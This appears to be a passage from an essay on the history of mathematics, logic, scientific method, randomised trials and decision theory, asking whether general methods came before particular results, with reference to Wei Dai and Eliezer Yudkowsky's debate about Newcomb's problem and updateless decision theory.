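René Descartes had quicker success with a general method. An ancient problem, recorded by Pappus in the fourth century AD, starts with several fixed lines. With four lines, the task is to find all the points for which the product of the distances to two of them is in a given ratio to the product of the distances to the other two. Greek geometers knew that the answer for three or four lines is a conic section, such as a circle, ellipse or parabola, but Pappus reported that nobody had found a general answer for more than four.

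The Dutch scholar Jacob Golius sent Descartes the problem in 1631, and it became the central problem in his *Géométrie* (1637). Descartes described each point by two lengths, x and y. The distance to any line is then a simple expression in x and y, and the condition on the products becomes an equation. For example, the four lines could be the sides of a square, x = 0, x = 1, y = 0 and y = 1. If the product of the distances to the first two must equal the product of the distances to the last two, part of the answer is the circle x² + y² = x + y, which passes through the square's corners.

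The same steps work for five lines. One of Descartes's examples has four parallel lines at equal distances and a fifth that crosses them at right angles. If the parallels are at y = −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the fifth line is x = 0, one version of the condition is

(y + 1)(y − 1)(y − 2) = xy

Anyone can plot this curve by choosing a value for y and solving for x, even though it isn't a conic. Descartes needed no new idea to go from four lines to five or fifty, so for more than four lines the method came first. The older results for three and four lines still mattered, because they gave him the problem and known answers to compare with his own.

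### Theory builders and problem solvers

Mathematicians disagree about how far others should follow this way of working. Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, distinguishes those who solve problems to understand mathematics from those who want to understand mathematics so they can solve problems. He accepts that in some fields, such as algebraic number theory, progress often depends on combining a great deal of existing theory. But he defends combinatorics, his own field, where people attack many problems more or less from first principles and general ideas tend to emerge from particular proofs.

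His main example is a result by Paul Erdős, where the general method came out of a single solved problem. Erdős showed that if you join every pair of 32 points with a line, you can colour each line red or blue so that no ten points have all the lines between them the same colour. He coloured the lines at random. There are about 64.5 million groups of ten points, and each has a chance of 1 in 2⁴⁴ of being all one colour, so the expected number of such groups is about four in a million. Since that is less than one, some colouring must have none. Gowers writes that the principle behind this short proof is that a random choice often works when the best examples have to be evenly spread out, and that once people absorbed it, other problems went from impossible to almost trivial.

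Grothendieck built theory to solve specific problems, although his work looks like the opposite. *Mathematics without Apologies*, quoted in *Problem solvers and theory builders*, counts him among the most ambitious theory builders and adds that everything he and Robert Langlands built "was addressed to specific problems with ancient roots". Weil had told him exactly what to prove, and the results for curves had shown that it was probably true. Those results came decades before the general theory, but for shapes of higher dimension the theory mostly came first, and it led to results that nobody had been able to prove before. So the case supports building a theory before the answer when people can already state the answer precisely and test the theory on solved examples. It is much weaker evidence for starting with theory when they can't do either.

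## Logic and scientific method: were the methods found before the results?

Dai's claim that philosophers found methods instead of answering questions one at a time is much broader than the story of the Weil conjectures can support. If he is right about logic and science, the methods should be older than the results, or results should at least have come faster once people had the methods. The methods were not older than the results in either field. The evidence fits the second expectation better, especially where the method gave people a reliable way to check answers.

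### Geometry before logic

Sattler (2025), in *Philosophy of Mathematics from the Pythagoreans to Euclid*, identifies the oldest surviving Greek mathematical text as a long fragment by Hippocrates of Chios, from the fifth century BC. It survives because a pupil of Aristotle's included it in a history of geometry, which a later commentator quoted. Hodges (2011), in *Reconciling Greek mathematics and Greek logic*, reproduces a translation. The fragment is about lunes, crescents bounded by two circular arcs.

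The simplest lune starts from a right-angled triangle with two equal sides. A semicircle drawn on the longest side passes through the right angle, and it consists of the triangle and two thin segments, one outside each short side. A flatter arc is then drawn over the longest side so that it cuts off a larger segment of the same shape as the thin ones. Hippocrates had shown that the areas of similar segments are proportional to the squares on their bases. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square on the long side equals the other two squares together, so the large segment has the same area as the two thin ones together. Removing the large segment from the semicircle leaves the lune, and removing the two thin ones leaves the triangle, so the lune has the same area as the triangle, although both its edges are curved.

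Hippocrates proved this about a century before Aristotle worked out the first system of formal logic.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| About 440 BC | Hippocrates finds the areas of lunes |
| About 350 BC | Aristotle describes the syllogism |
| About 300 BC | Euclid compiles the *Elements* |
| 1879 | Gottlob Frege publishes a logic that can handle relations |
| 1935 | Gerhard Gentzen publishes rules modelled on how mathematicians reason |

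A syllogism is an argument from two premises that share a term. In the most important kind, which medieval logicians called Barbara, every C is a B and every B is an A, so every C is an A. *Aristotle and Mathematics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Aristotle took the mathematics of his day as a model for science in general and thought most mathematical proofs had the form of Barbara.

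Dai could cite the philosopher Jonathan Barnes, quoted in Mancosu and Mugnai's *Syllogistic Logic and Mathematical Proof* (2023), who notes that Aristotle recommended building every science from axioms before Euclid wrote the book that became the standard example. But Hippocrates seems to have written the first *Elements* more than a century before Euclid's, and Aristotle drew on what mathematicians were already doing in Plato's Academy. Sattler thinks that mathematics influenced philosophy through its rigour, its axioms and its use of deduction. Credit is also hard to divide between the two subjects, because several early Greek thinkers, such as Archytas and Democritus, worked in both.

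### A step that is not a syllogism

Euclid's first theorem shows how to draw a triangle with three equal sides on a given line AB. One circle has its centre at A and passes through B, and another has its centre at B and passes through A. C is one of the points where the circles cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so AC equals BC.

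That last step is valid, but it is not a syllogism. Each sentence in a syllogism joins a subject to a predicate, so the premises would have to read "AC is a thing equal to AB" and "BC is a thing equal to AB". These premises share only a predicate, so no syllogistic conclusion follows, just as "every cat is a mammal" and "every dog is a mammal" don't establish whether cats are dogs. The conclusion also needs the predicate "equal to BC", which is in neither premise. The step works because of what "equal" means as a relation between two things, but a syllogism treats "equal to AB" as a single term.

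Ancient logicians noticed the problem. In the second century AD, the physician Galen proposed a third kind of syllogism for relations. One of his examples from arithmetic was that if Theo owns twice as much as Dio, and Philo twice as much as Theo, then Philo owns four times as much as Dio. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, accepted that such conclusions follow but denied that the arguments were syllogisms as they stood. To make a syllogism of the argument that A equals C because both equal B, he added Euclid's axiom that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and merged the two premises into one, "A and C are equal to the same thing".

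Alexander's version ends in a syllogism, but most of the reasoning is in the merging. Someone has to see that the AB in one premise is the AB in the other, and no syllogism covers that step. The Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna) made a similar repair in the eleventh century. In Hodges's reconstruction, the argument takes six steps, and the axiom doesn't come in until the fifth.

Frege solved this by letting a sentence have more than one replaceable part. "Equals" is then a relation with two empty places, and the axiom becomes "for any x, y and z, if x equals z and y equals z, then x equals y." Substituting AC for x, BC for y and AB for z gives Euclid's step. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, independently developed a similar logic in the 1880s.

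The new logic could also represent how "every" and "some" combine in a sentence. Euclid proved that for every number there is some larger prime, which is different from the false claim that some prime is larger than every number. Mathematicians had relied on such distinctions for more than two thousand years before logicians had a good notation for them.

### Did logicians supply proofs or describe them?

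For most of that time, logicians did not even describe mathematical proofs accurately. Mancosu and Mugnai call Aristotle's claim about how mathematicians prove theorems "empirically false". They credit Alessandro Piccolomini, in the sixteenth century, with the first detailed attempt to turn a geometrical proof into syllogisms. In the seventeenth century, Joachim Jungius and Johannes Vagetius recognised that mathematicians need arguments about relations, and that most of these cannot be reduced to syllogisms. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made the same objection about the simple step from Euclid (Mancosu and Mugnai 2023, *Thomas Reid, William Hamilton, and Augustus De Morgan*, a chapter of the same book). William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works, still tried to rewrite that step as a syllogism.

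Mathematicians kept proving theorems anyway. Frédéric Morneau-Guérin, who reviewed the book for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, attributes the long neglect of the problem mainly to the separation of logic from mathematics. Medieval universities taught logic with grammar and rhetoric, and arithmetic and geometry in another part of the course. As late as 1868, Augustus De Morgan, who worked in both subjects, complained that "mathematicians care no more for logic than logicians for mathematics".

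Better logic might have saved mathematicians some mistakes. In 1821 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem that, as most people read it, says that if a sequence of unbroken curves settles down at every point, the curve it settles on is also unbroken. The curves y = x, y = x², y = x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a counterexample. They all have height 1 at x = 1 but sink towards 0 everywhere to the left, so the final curve has a jump. The height first drops below 0.01 at the 7th power when x = 0.5, and at the 459th when x = 0.99. No single power brings the height below 0.01 for every x below 1, although each x has some power that does.

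This is the same confusion between "every" and "some", and Frege's notation makes it easy to see. But Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions to Cauchy's theorem in 1826, and other mathematicians had identified the missing condition by 1848, three decades before Frege published it. They found the condition by studying particular series for which the theorem failed.

Frege and Gentzen both started from proofs that mathematicians already accepted. Frege wanted to know whether the proofs of arithmetic depended on hidden assumptions. He later tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms of his system led to a contradiction. Logicians kept arithmetic and changed the axioms, because they were much surer of arithmetic than of the method. Gentzen wanted rules as close as possible to real mathematical reasoning, so he included a rule for making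 an assumption, seeing what follows and then dropping it, as a geometer does after "suppose the lines meet".

Logic did become a source of new mathematical results, but only after more than two millennia in which mathematicians mostly managed without it. Around 1930, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that can decide, in principle, whether any statement of elementary geometry is true. Others used logic to prove that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. In 1965, James Ax and Simon Kochen used it to prove most of a conjecture by the algebraist Emil Artin about when certain equations have solutions.

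Formal logic has been more generally useful for checking proofs. Someone who has no idea why a proof works can check it line by line if it is written out in a system like Frege's, but they can't use the rules to come up with a step such as drawing two circles.

### Experiments before Bacon

In 1620, Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and philosopher, published the most famous early manual of scientific method, *Novum Organum*, or "new instrument". He chose the title because he meant the book to replace Aristotle's works on logic, the *Organon*. He told investigators to list cases where something occurs, similar cases where it does not, and cases where it occurs to different degrees, and then to rule out explanations that do not fit all three lists.

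By then, some of the best-known discoveries of early modern science were already in print. In *De Magnete* (1600), William Gilbert reported that the tilt of a compass needle varies across a magnetised sphere much as it does across the Earth, and concluded that the Earth is a magnet. He also tested which materials attract light objects after being rubbed, and his word for them gave us "electricity". In this case, the commenter was right to tell Dai that electricity was easier to discover than a philosophy of science that explains how to discover it.

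In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse. He had rejected a theory with a circular orbit because it missed Tycho Brahe's observations by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and he trusted Brahe to be more accurate than that. In 1610 Galileo reported four moons circling Jupiter, after watching them change position from night to night. Neither had a manual of method like Bacon's to follow. Bacon, however, knew about some of these discoveries. He discussed Galileo's telescope and complained that Gilbert had built a whole philosophy out of the magnet.

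Bacon tried his method on a real problem, the nature of heat. From his lists, he concluded provisionally that heat is a kind of motion. This is close to the modern view, but physicists did not settle on it until the nineteenth century, after measurements and mathematics that Bacon's lists could not have supplied.

An earlier case fits Dai's account somewhat better. In the preface to his *Book of Optics*, written in the early eleventh century, Ibn al-Haytham proposed to start from observation, move on gradually, and criticise his premises along the way. In one experiment, he placed several lamps opposite a small opening into a dark room. Each lamp made its own patch of light on the far wall, and when he covered one lamp, only its patch disappeared. The light had therefore travelled in straight lines and had not mixed in the opening. The book stated a method alongside its results, six centuries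 before Bacon. But the same man wrote both, and he was correcting and extending a Greek tradition of optics more than a thousand years old.

The Cambridge scholar William Whewell held that anyone who wants to know how people make discoveries should first study the discoveries they have made. He followed this order himself, publishing a history of the sciences in 1837 and *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* in 1840. He also doubted that any rules for discovery could work for everyone, because a discovery requires an idea that is not in the observations, such as Kepler's ellipse.

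Whewell chose and arranged the history himself, so it isn't independent evidence for his view. But his rival John Stuart Mill, who disagreed with him about Kepler, also relied on it, and wrote that without it he would probably not have written the corresponding part of his own book on scientific reasoning. Karl Popper, who argued in 1934 that scientists should try to refute their theories, traced the idea partly to the eclipse expedition of 1919, which could have refuted Einstein's theory of gravity.

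Philosophers also kept working on individual scientific problems after they had a method. In 1687, Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, 67 years after Bacon's book. This is the kind of work that Dai says philosophers gave up in favour of finding methods.

### The randomised trial

A better example for Dai comes from medicine. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find, and gave each pair a different remedy, including cider, vinegar and sea water. The two who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty after six days. Lind published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795. Two patients per remedy is a small sample, and whoever assigns the remedies can, even unintentionally, give the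 best one to the patients most likely to recover.

Randomisation deals with the second problem. In a psychology experiment in the 1880s, Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow used shuffled cards to decide whether the next weight a person felt would be heavier or lighter. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the general theory in the 1920s while working on crop experiments. His best-known illustration is a woman who says she can taste whether the milk went into a cup of tea first. She gets eight cups in random order and has to pick out the four that had the milk poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't tell the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four. Because the order is random, this is true even if some cups are hotter or stronger than others.

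In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had used random numbers in sealed envelopes to assign 107 patients to either the drug or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given only bed rest. The investigators put the odds of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a hundred. Many patients' infections became resistant to the drug, and a further randomised trial soon showed that adding a second drug largely prevented this.

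Doctors knew of some effective treatments long before 1948, including quinine for malaria, vaccination against smallpox and insulin for diabetes. By date, then, the object-level solutions in this class came before the method. But Fisher built his theory from probability theory and the practical problems of comparing fields with uneven soil, not from what those treatments had in common, so the method might have been developed without them.

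It then answered many open questions. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, showed in 1988 that aspirin cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes over the next five weeks from 11.8 to 9.4 per cent. Trials have also overturned accepted answers. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. When investigators later tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

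The randomised trial meets the definition of a method for a large class of questions about whether one treatment works better than another, but it is not a method for finding treatments to try. Albert Schatz found streptomycin in 1943 by searching through soil microbes, and researchers later tested it in a randomised trial.

### How much a late method can matter

Dai can accept all these dates and still reasonably reply that people can come to understand a method late and benefit from it for centuries. In a comment under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that he wants to understand what people do when they do philosophy at least as well as we now understand "doing math" or "doing science". Hippocrates didn't need Frege's logic, but modern mathematicians can use it to check proofs in ways he could not, and almost every patient who takes a new drug benefits from work like Fisher's.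 For someone deciding what to work on next, the number of open questions a method would settle matters more than whether the first one was answered without it.

This is a strong reason to value methods, but it changes what we can learn from the history about how to find them. Frege had more than two thousand years of accepted proofs to work from, and Whewell had centuries of accepted discoveries. Fisher depended less on past answers, but his method only works where people can agree on how to measure the result, for example by counting deaths. Philosophers have fewer accepted answers than mathematicians and nothing as easy to count as deaths. One of Dai's readers wrote that philosophers produce plenty of hypotheses but have few ways to refute them, so the list of credible answers tends to grow.

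Other readers questioned how much credit philosophers deserve for the methods. One argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking them into parts that a science can handle, but only "once in a blue moon" outline a method, as Popper did. Another thought that Popper's advice now follows from the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, which gives science a firmer basis than philosophers had provided. On that view, a method that starts in philosophy may still need mathematicians to complete it.

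### Science outrunning philosophy

Dai later drew a gloomier lesson from his account. He suggested that inventing logic, mathematical proof and scientific method had been a mistake, though he called the suggestion "not entirely serious". In his view, these inventions sped up science and technology permanently but helped philosophy only for a while, by spreading the influence of the cultures that produced them, which he thought were better than average at philosophy. Once the methods were written down, others could copy them and become good at science without becoming any better at philosophy. He gave China and AI as present or possible examples. He joked that he wished the inventors had solved metaphilosophy first or kept their advances secret. More seriously, he said philosophers should have worked much harder on metaphilosophy while they had the advantage.

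One reader objected that nobody could have understood values or philosophy without mathematics and logic, so the alternative history was never possible. Another replied that this was far from certain, since Darwin worked out much of the theory of evolution with very little mathematics. The second reader would have preferred more work on what values are. Dai answered that moral philosophers have long studied values, which suggests further progress is hard, while too few people have worked on metaphilosophy for anyone to know how hard it is.

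The dates are another problem for the joke. Keeping logic secret would hardly have slowed the geometers, who were already using arguments that no logician could yet express, and Gilbert and Kepler would have published without Bacon. Secrecy would have made more difference with a method like the randomised trial, which a hospital can copy from a written protocol without knowing any philosophy of probability.

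## Decision theory: from gambling puzzles to Newcomb's problem

Decision theory grew out of questions about gambling. For its first three hundred years, its history looks rather like that of areas under curves, in that people worked on particular games and then found principles that covered many of them. The last half-century is harder to classify because philosophers still disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem, one of the field's central puzzles and the background to the 2009 exchange between Yudkowsky and Dai.

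### The problem of points

Two players each stake 32 gold coins on a match that goes to the first to win three games. Each has an even chance in every game. They have to stop when one of them leads 2–1. How should they divide the 64 coins?

Luca Pacioli's 1494 textbook divided the money in proportion to the games won, which would give the leader about 43. In 1556 Niccolò Tartaglia objected that if the players stopped after a single game, this rule would give the winner of that game all the money, however long the match was meant to be. His own rule compared the size of the lead with the length of the match. But in a match to 100, it treats a lead of 65–55 the same as a lead of 99–89, even though at 99–89 the leader needs only one more game. Tartaglia doubted that any division would satisfy both players.

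Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat settled the question in 1654, in letters translated in *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009). Pascal looked one game ahead. If the leader wins the next game, he takes all 64 coins. If he loses, the score is 2–2 and each player should take back 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should get 32 + 16 = 48.

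This answer can be used to find the next one. If the leader is ahead 2–0, the next round will leave him with either 64 coins or a 2–1 lead worth 48, so he should get the average, 56. If he is ahead 1–0, it will leave him with either a 2–0 lead worth 56 or a tie worth 32, so he should get 44.

Fermat counted the ways the match could end. At 1–0, the leader needs two more wins and his opponent three, so four more games are enough to settle it. Four games can go 16 ways, and the leader wins at least two games in 11 of them. His share is 11/16 of 64, which is again 44. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that the match might end after two or three games, so it was wrong to count as if there would always be four. Pascal replied that the players could agree to play all four without changing who wins.

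Nobody had given Pascal and Fermat a definition of a fair division, so the agreement between their methods was evidence that they were right. Pascal wrote that "truth is the same in Toulouse as in Paris". Comparing methods also exposed a mistake by Pascal, who thought at first that Fermat's counting failed for three players. He had ignored the order in which the players won their games, and he accepted Fermat's explanation.

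The problem of points was at least 160 years old when Pascal and Fermat solved it, but the accepted answer and the method arrived in the same few months. They weren't the first to find the answer. *The Origin of Probability and The Problem of Points* mentions a manuscript from about 1400 with a numerically correct answer. *Backward induction and expected value calculations in an anonymous XVth century Italian manuscript* (Blavatskyy, 2023) describes another, whose writer worked backwards from the end of the match, much as Pascal did. Neither manuscript seems to have influenced later mathematicians.

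The more general idea of expected value came slightly later. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), Christiaan Huygens knew only the general contents of the letters when he independently introduced expected winnings, and he published the first treatise on probability in 1657. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Anyone who could list the prizes and probabilities could now put a price on any game of chance, even a new one.

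### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which this price is absurd. In a simple version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes k tosses, the player wins 2ᵏ coins, so the prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even 100 coins to play, since the chance of winning more than 100 is only 1 in 64.

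Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known answer in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy. He argued that people should average the usefulness of the prizes, now called their utility, instead of the amounts. An extra coin matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If its value is inversely proportional to what the person already has, then the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm. For a player who owns nothing else, the expected utility of the game is

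1/2 log 2 + 1/4 log 4 + 1/8 log 8 + ... = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) log 2 = 2 log 2 = log 4

So the game is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed 4 coins. A player who starts with 1,000 coins should pay up to about 11 to play.

The puzzle alone does not show that the logarithm is right. Ten years earlier, Gabriel Cramer had suggested using the square root of the prize, which makes the game worth about 5.8 coins. Bernoulli chose the logarithm because of his view of what money is worth to people, which he could have held without hearing of the game.

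His answer also fails for a game that differs only in its prizes. In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected utility becomes infinite again. For example, if the prize is e raised to the power 2ᵏ, its natural logarithm is 2ᵏ, so each term in the sum is 1 again.

### What the axioms added

Bernoulli had assumed that people should maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived that rule from simpler conditions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, with the proof in the 1947 edition. In modern form, there are four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

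1. Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. The preferences never go round in a circle.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. We can measure this function by assigning £1,000 a utility of 1 and £0 a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between £400 for certain and an even chance of £1,000 or nothing, then £400 has a utility of 1/2 for that person.

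Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. Someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin toss, for the same prize, thinks rain is more likely than not. This extended the theory from games of chance to events with no known odds. Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's axioms put an upper limit on utility, which rules out games like Menger's.

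The axioms left several questions open. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't establish that Bernoulli was right about money, because someone with logarithmic utility can satisfy them and so can someone who values every coin equally. Savage's axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Savage also assumed that a person's choice doesn't affect which state the world is in, so he didn't have to explain what it means for a choice to affect something.

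The French economist Maurice Allais tested the theory with a pair of choices. Savage restated them as a lottery with a hundred tickets, one of which the organisers draw at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

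Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because it is certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because the prize is so much bigger. Savage did too at first. But the two gambles in each pair give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and on the other tickets Gamble 1 matches Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 matches Gamble 4. Preferring 1 and 4 therefore breaks the fourth condition. When Savage saw this, he changed his mind about the second pair and said he had corrected an error. Allais concluded instead that the axiom was wrong.

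### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a harder puzzle, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted that the player would take it alone, or left it empty if they predicted that the player would take both.

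| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory*, the player treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the player takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected prize is $990,000. If the player takes both, the probability is 0.01, and the expected prize is $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The player should therefore take one box, and this holds for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

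Under *causal decision theory*, the player considers only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the choice can't change the probability p that the million is there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the player should take both.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. Many of the rest were undecided or rejected the options offered.

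A second puzzle, the smoking lesion, is a problem for evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Somebody who enjoys smoking gains nothing by quitting, because that won't remove the lesion, so causal decision theory favours smoking. But smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so not smoking is evidence that one doesn't have it, and evidential theory seems to favour quitting.

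### Theories built around the cases

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second shows, although neither has affected the other. Even a person who knows how both machines started out can still learn about one display from the other if they haven't done the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore added the unknown answer to the causal diagram, as if it were a common cause of both displays.

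He then treated a decision as the answer to a calculation. If the predictor predicts the player's choice by running the same calculation, the player should choose as though the choice sets the result in both places. A player who takes one box then expects to find the million. The lesion does not depend on the result of the calculation, so the same player smokes.

*Timeless decision theory* did not cover every case that Yudkowsky cared about. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor pays an agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the $100. An agent who takes the result into account sees paying only as a $100 loss. Dai's original proposal has the agent choose the reply that does best on average over both results of the toss, even though it has seen heads. Paying is then worth 1/2 ×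 $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. This became known as *updateless decision theory*, because the agent does not update its probabilities after seeing the coin.

Dai also tested the proposal on a problem with an accepted answer. A program has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. An ordinary reasoner would update after every draw. Dai's program never updates, but it scores best on average if it gives the share of red balls still in the urn as its prediction each time, which is the same prediction the ordinary reasoner would make.

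*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, develops the same ideas. In one of its main examples, a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she can predict that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach town. If he follows causal or evidential theory, he won't pay once he is safe, so she leaves him there. She rescues him if he follows functional theory, because he will then pay.

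Critics also argue from cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on the theory, explaining why he thought it was wrong. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out children, the man would probably never have been born. Under the theory, he should therefore have children and be miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and be happier.

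These theories also had sources other than a list of cases. In the 2009 thread, Dai said that he and Yudkowsky had reached the same idea from different directions. Dai had started from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists, in which case a choice could have only logical consequences. He later gave puzzles about what observers should believe about their own place in the world as his first reason for avoiding updating. Cases also affected the details. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *updateless decision theory* suggests that Dai may have chosen a more evidential version partly because many people around him thought rational agents could cooperate when their decisions were correlated.

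### Three levels

The dispute about order runs together three kinds of question.

| Level | Gambling | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The right choice in one case | The leader gets 48 coins | Disputed |
| A theory that gives choices | Expected utility | Several rival theories |
| A procedure that finds theories | None | None |

A decision theory is a method for a card player choosing bets, but an object-level answer for a philosopher looking for the right theory. We can therefore learn little about how people get from decision theories to methods for finding them by studying how they got from gambling puzzles to decision theories.

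The gambling cases concern the first step and partly support each side. The puzzles came before the theory and showed where it was wrong. But expected value also let people price any number of new games, which is the kind of speed-up Dai meant when he said that people had developed decision theory instead of making decisions one at a time.

Yudkowsky's example is about the second step. People found expected utility without a procedure for finding decision theories, and there is still no such procedure. This fits his claim, but as Dai complained, few people have looked for one.

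Picking a decision theory is itself a decision, so we could ask an agent which theory it would switch to. But its answer depends on the theory it starts with, so this can't tell us which theory to start with. Yudkowsky considered such a switch under Dai's proposal. Suppose a program that uses causal decision theory can rewrite itself at 7 a.m., before facing Newcomb's problem. It will rewrite itself to take one box whenever the predictor examines its code after 7, because the new code can influence the prediction. If the predictor looked at 6:59, the rewrite comes too late to affect the prediction, so the program will still take both boxes. Yudkowsky thought that common sense would reject this cut-off, but causal decision theory gives the program no reason to do so.

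### Dai's second thoughts

By 2023 Dai was less confident that he had found the right theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems that updateless theory had exposed or left open, and wrote that he was "really not sure" whether it was even on the right track. For example, the theory requires an agent that can read its own source code, which people can't do. It also assumes that an agent cares no more about itself than about its copies, which isn't true of most people.

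Another problem on the list is the game that a reader put to Yudkowsky in 2009. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two identical programs that reason this way both defect and get 1 each instead of 5.

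Suppose two timeless agents and one causal agent are paired at random from a pool, and none of them knows whom it is playing. A timeless agent has an even chance of meeting the other timeless agent. If it cooperates, it expects 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, the other timeless agent will too, so it gets 1 against either opponent. It therefore cooperates, and a causal agent paired with it gets 6. If the causal agent had been a third timeless agent, all three would have cooperated and it would have got 5. Dai asked why a causal agent should want to become a timeless one.

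One commenter wasn't troubled by this, because you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choices are tied to theirs. Another thought that later mathematical work supported the intuition behind updateless theory and many of its recommendations, even though no early version of the theory was correct. Dai said that in his experience, when a philosophical solution looks "a stone's throw away", new problems tend to appear. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved to metaphilosophy.

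Dai's doubts weaken Yudkowsky's example further. He had already denied in 2009 that he had found the right decision theory, and fourteen years later he seemed further from it. He explained that the theory had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several puzzles at once. The example therefore shows only an early start on the object-level problem. Dai's move to the meta-level can also be read as going against Yudkowsky's advice, because he thought it was a better use of his time after years of object-level work had produced more questions than answers.

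### Should verdicts on cases decide between theories?

Progress at the second level is hard to measure if people can't use the first level to test it. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that they shouldn't test it that way. In its example, a friend plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing feels right, then concludes for the same reason that the odds must be good. The friend should have worked out the odds first. Calling an action the right choice means that there are good reasons for it, so a strong feeling that it is right can't be one of those reasons.

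On this view, cases are still useful for discovering reasons. Many people feel sure that they should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of themselves. One possible reason is that it makes sense to choose whichever option would be the best news. Another is that a person *is* the algorithm that both copies run, and so controls both choices. The author wants us to ask whether we believe either of these when we aren't thinking about the dilemma. The author finds the second doubtful, since a decision-maker seems to be a human being, not an algorithm. It would be backwards to adopt that picture of ourselves because it leads to cooperation.

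By this standard, Bernoulli did rather well, because his view of money is plausible on its own. The axioms do worse, since the standard approach derives a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles, while the author thinks that what we value should explain what we prefer.

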